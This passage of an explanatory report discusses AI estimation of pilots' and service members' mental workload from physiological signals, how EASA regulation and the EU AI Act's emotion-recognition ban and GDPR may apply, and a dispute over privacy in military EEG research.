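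Vogl says that the proposal is untested and that the observations in the example are invented. To test it, Vogl suggests degrading the signals and comparing a system that has the checks with one that has the same models and aids but no checks. If the checks do not improve decisions or results, Vogl writes, "the additional complexity is not justified".

### What aviation regulators have decided

No aviation rule yet specifies when a workload estimate may change a cockpit's automation. Vogl cites US guidance on aviation software and EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning, which covers how developers should check a trained model, explain its output and keep people in charge. Neither establishes that acting on an operator's estimated state is acceptable.

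EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, sets out detailed requirements for trustworthy AI in line with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace, the proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses. In June, EASA extended its guidance to more advanced automation, including operations where the human user may not be present.

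Berlenga's survey suggests that the people such rules would affect want them. In one scenario, an AI system on the ground monitors a lone pilot's heartbeat, brain activity and eye movements to determine when to intervene. Of the 182 people who gave a view on accepting it, 52% were in favour and 35% against. But 93% of all respondents wanted regulation, and 44% distrusted that their data would stay private, while 37% trusted that it would. One critic objected that a pilot "won't be an 'average human'", which is the central weakness of a group model. The respondents all had some connection with AI and chose to take part, so they may not represent pilots in general.

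### Does EU law treat workload as an emotion?

The AI Act prohibits employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The prohibition applies only to systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. The law firm Freshfields lists facial expressions, typing patterns and body movements as examples of such data. A workload estimate based only on the number of aircraft would fall outside the definition, but one based on heartbeat or EEG probably meets the biometric requirement.

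Whether it meets the first part is less clear. The Act's explanatory text, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 18*, gives anger, excitement and satisfaction as examples of emotions. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and mentions systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. Mental workload appears in neither list. It is not an emotion in the ordinary sense, but not clearly a physical state either. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* suggests that attentiveness, focus and boredom may count as emotions under the Act, and workload is close to all three.

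On the most plausible reading, a system that estimates only workload falls outside the prohibition, but one that infers stress, frustration or boredom may fall within it. The choice of label could therefore affect whether the prohibition applies. The NASA-TLX includes a frustration rating, so a model trained to reproduce its score is partly inferring an emotion.

Even a system that infers emotions could be lawful in a cockpit. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* includes emotion detection at work for medical or safety reasons among its examples of permitted uses. Emotion recognition that falls outside the ban still counts as high-risk and faces stricter requirements, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. An airline that used the estimates to prevent accidents would have a much stronger case than one that used them to decide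 on promotions.

Data-protection law also applies. On one reading, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to bodily measurements used to infer a person's state, but not to facial expressions on video. An employer would then need a specific legal exception to process the measurements. Some respondents to Berlenga's survey wanted the data deleted after use, while others would allow its use only for accident investigation. These wishes conflict because investigators can examine a wrong estimate only if a record of it has been kept.

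### The dispute over military brain data

The AI Act does not cover systems used solely for military purposes, and much of the research on workload estimation has military funding. *AI-powered military neurotech* (Sternstein, 2026) describes a $1.2 million project in which the US Air Force and the company Neurable are studying whether headphones with EEG sensors can track service members' "cognitive fitness". The headphones are meant to alert the wearer to changes, not to control automation, but they raise the same questions about the data. Another company, Aptima, is developing a helmet that monitors helicopter pilots' mental states, according to Bioethics Today's *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*.

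James Giordano of the US National Defense University, speaking for himself, told Sternstein that service members must be able to opt in or out at any time without penalty. Sean Pauzauskie of the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of brain data, warned that superiors could discriminate against people whose brains do not reach the desired state. He also noted that laboratory algorithms can already narrow down a person's identity from EEG. His colleague Jared Genser expects better AI to make anonymous recordings traceable to individuals.

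Neurable replied that its feedback is meant to inform users, not to enforce conformity, and that its sensors filter out unneeded data and encrypt the rest. William Aue of the Air Force Research Laboratory said the laboratory anonymises the recordings and fully informs the participants. He agreed that the military still needs to discuss ethical use as the technology matures.

These replies address concerns about hackers and the present study better than concerns about routine service. Encryption does not stop a commander with authorised access from using the data to assess someone, and a volunteer in a study can refuse more easily than a pilot whose assignment depends on wearing the sensors. Anonymity is also hard to combine with individual models because, unlike group models, they must link stored settings, and often recordings, to a particular operator. Keeping those settings on a device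 the operator controls would reduce the risk, although the operator would also have to be free to withhold them.
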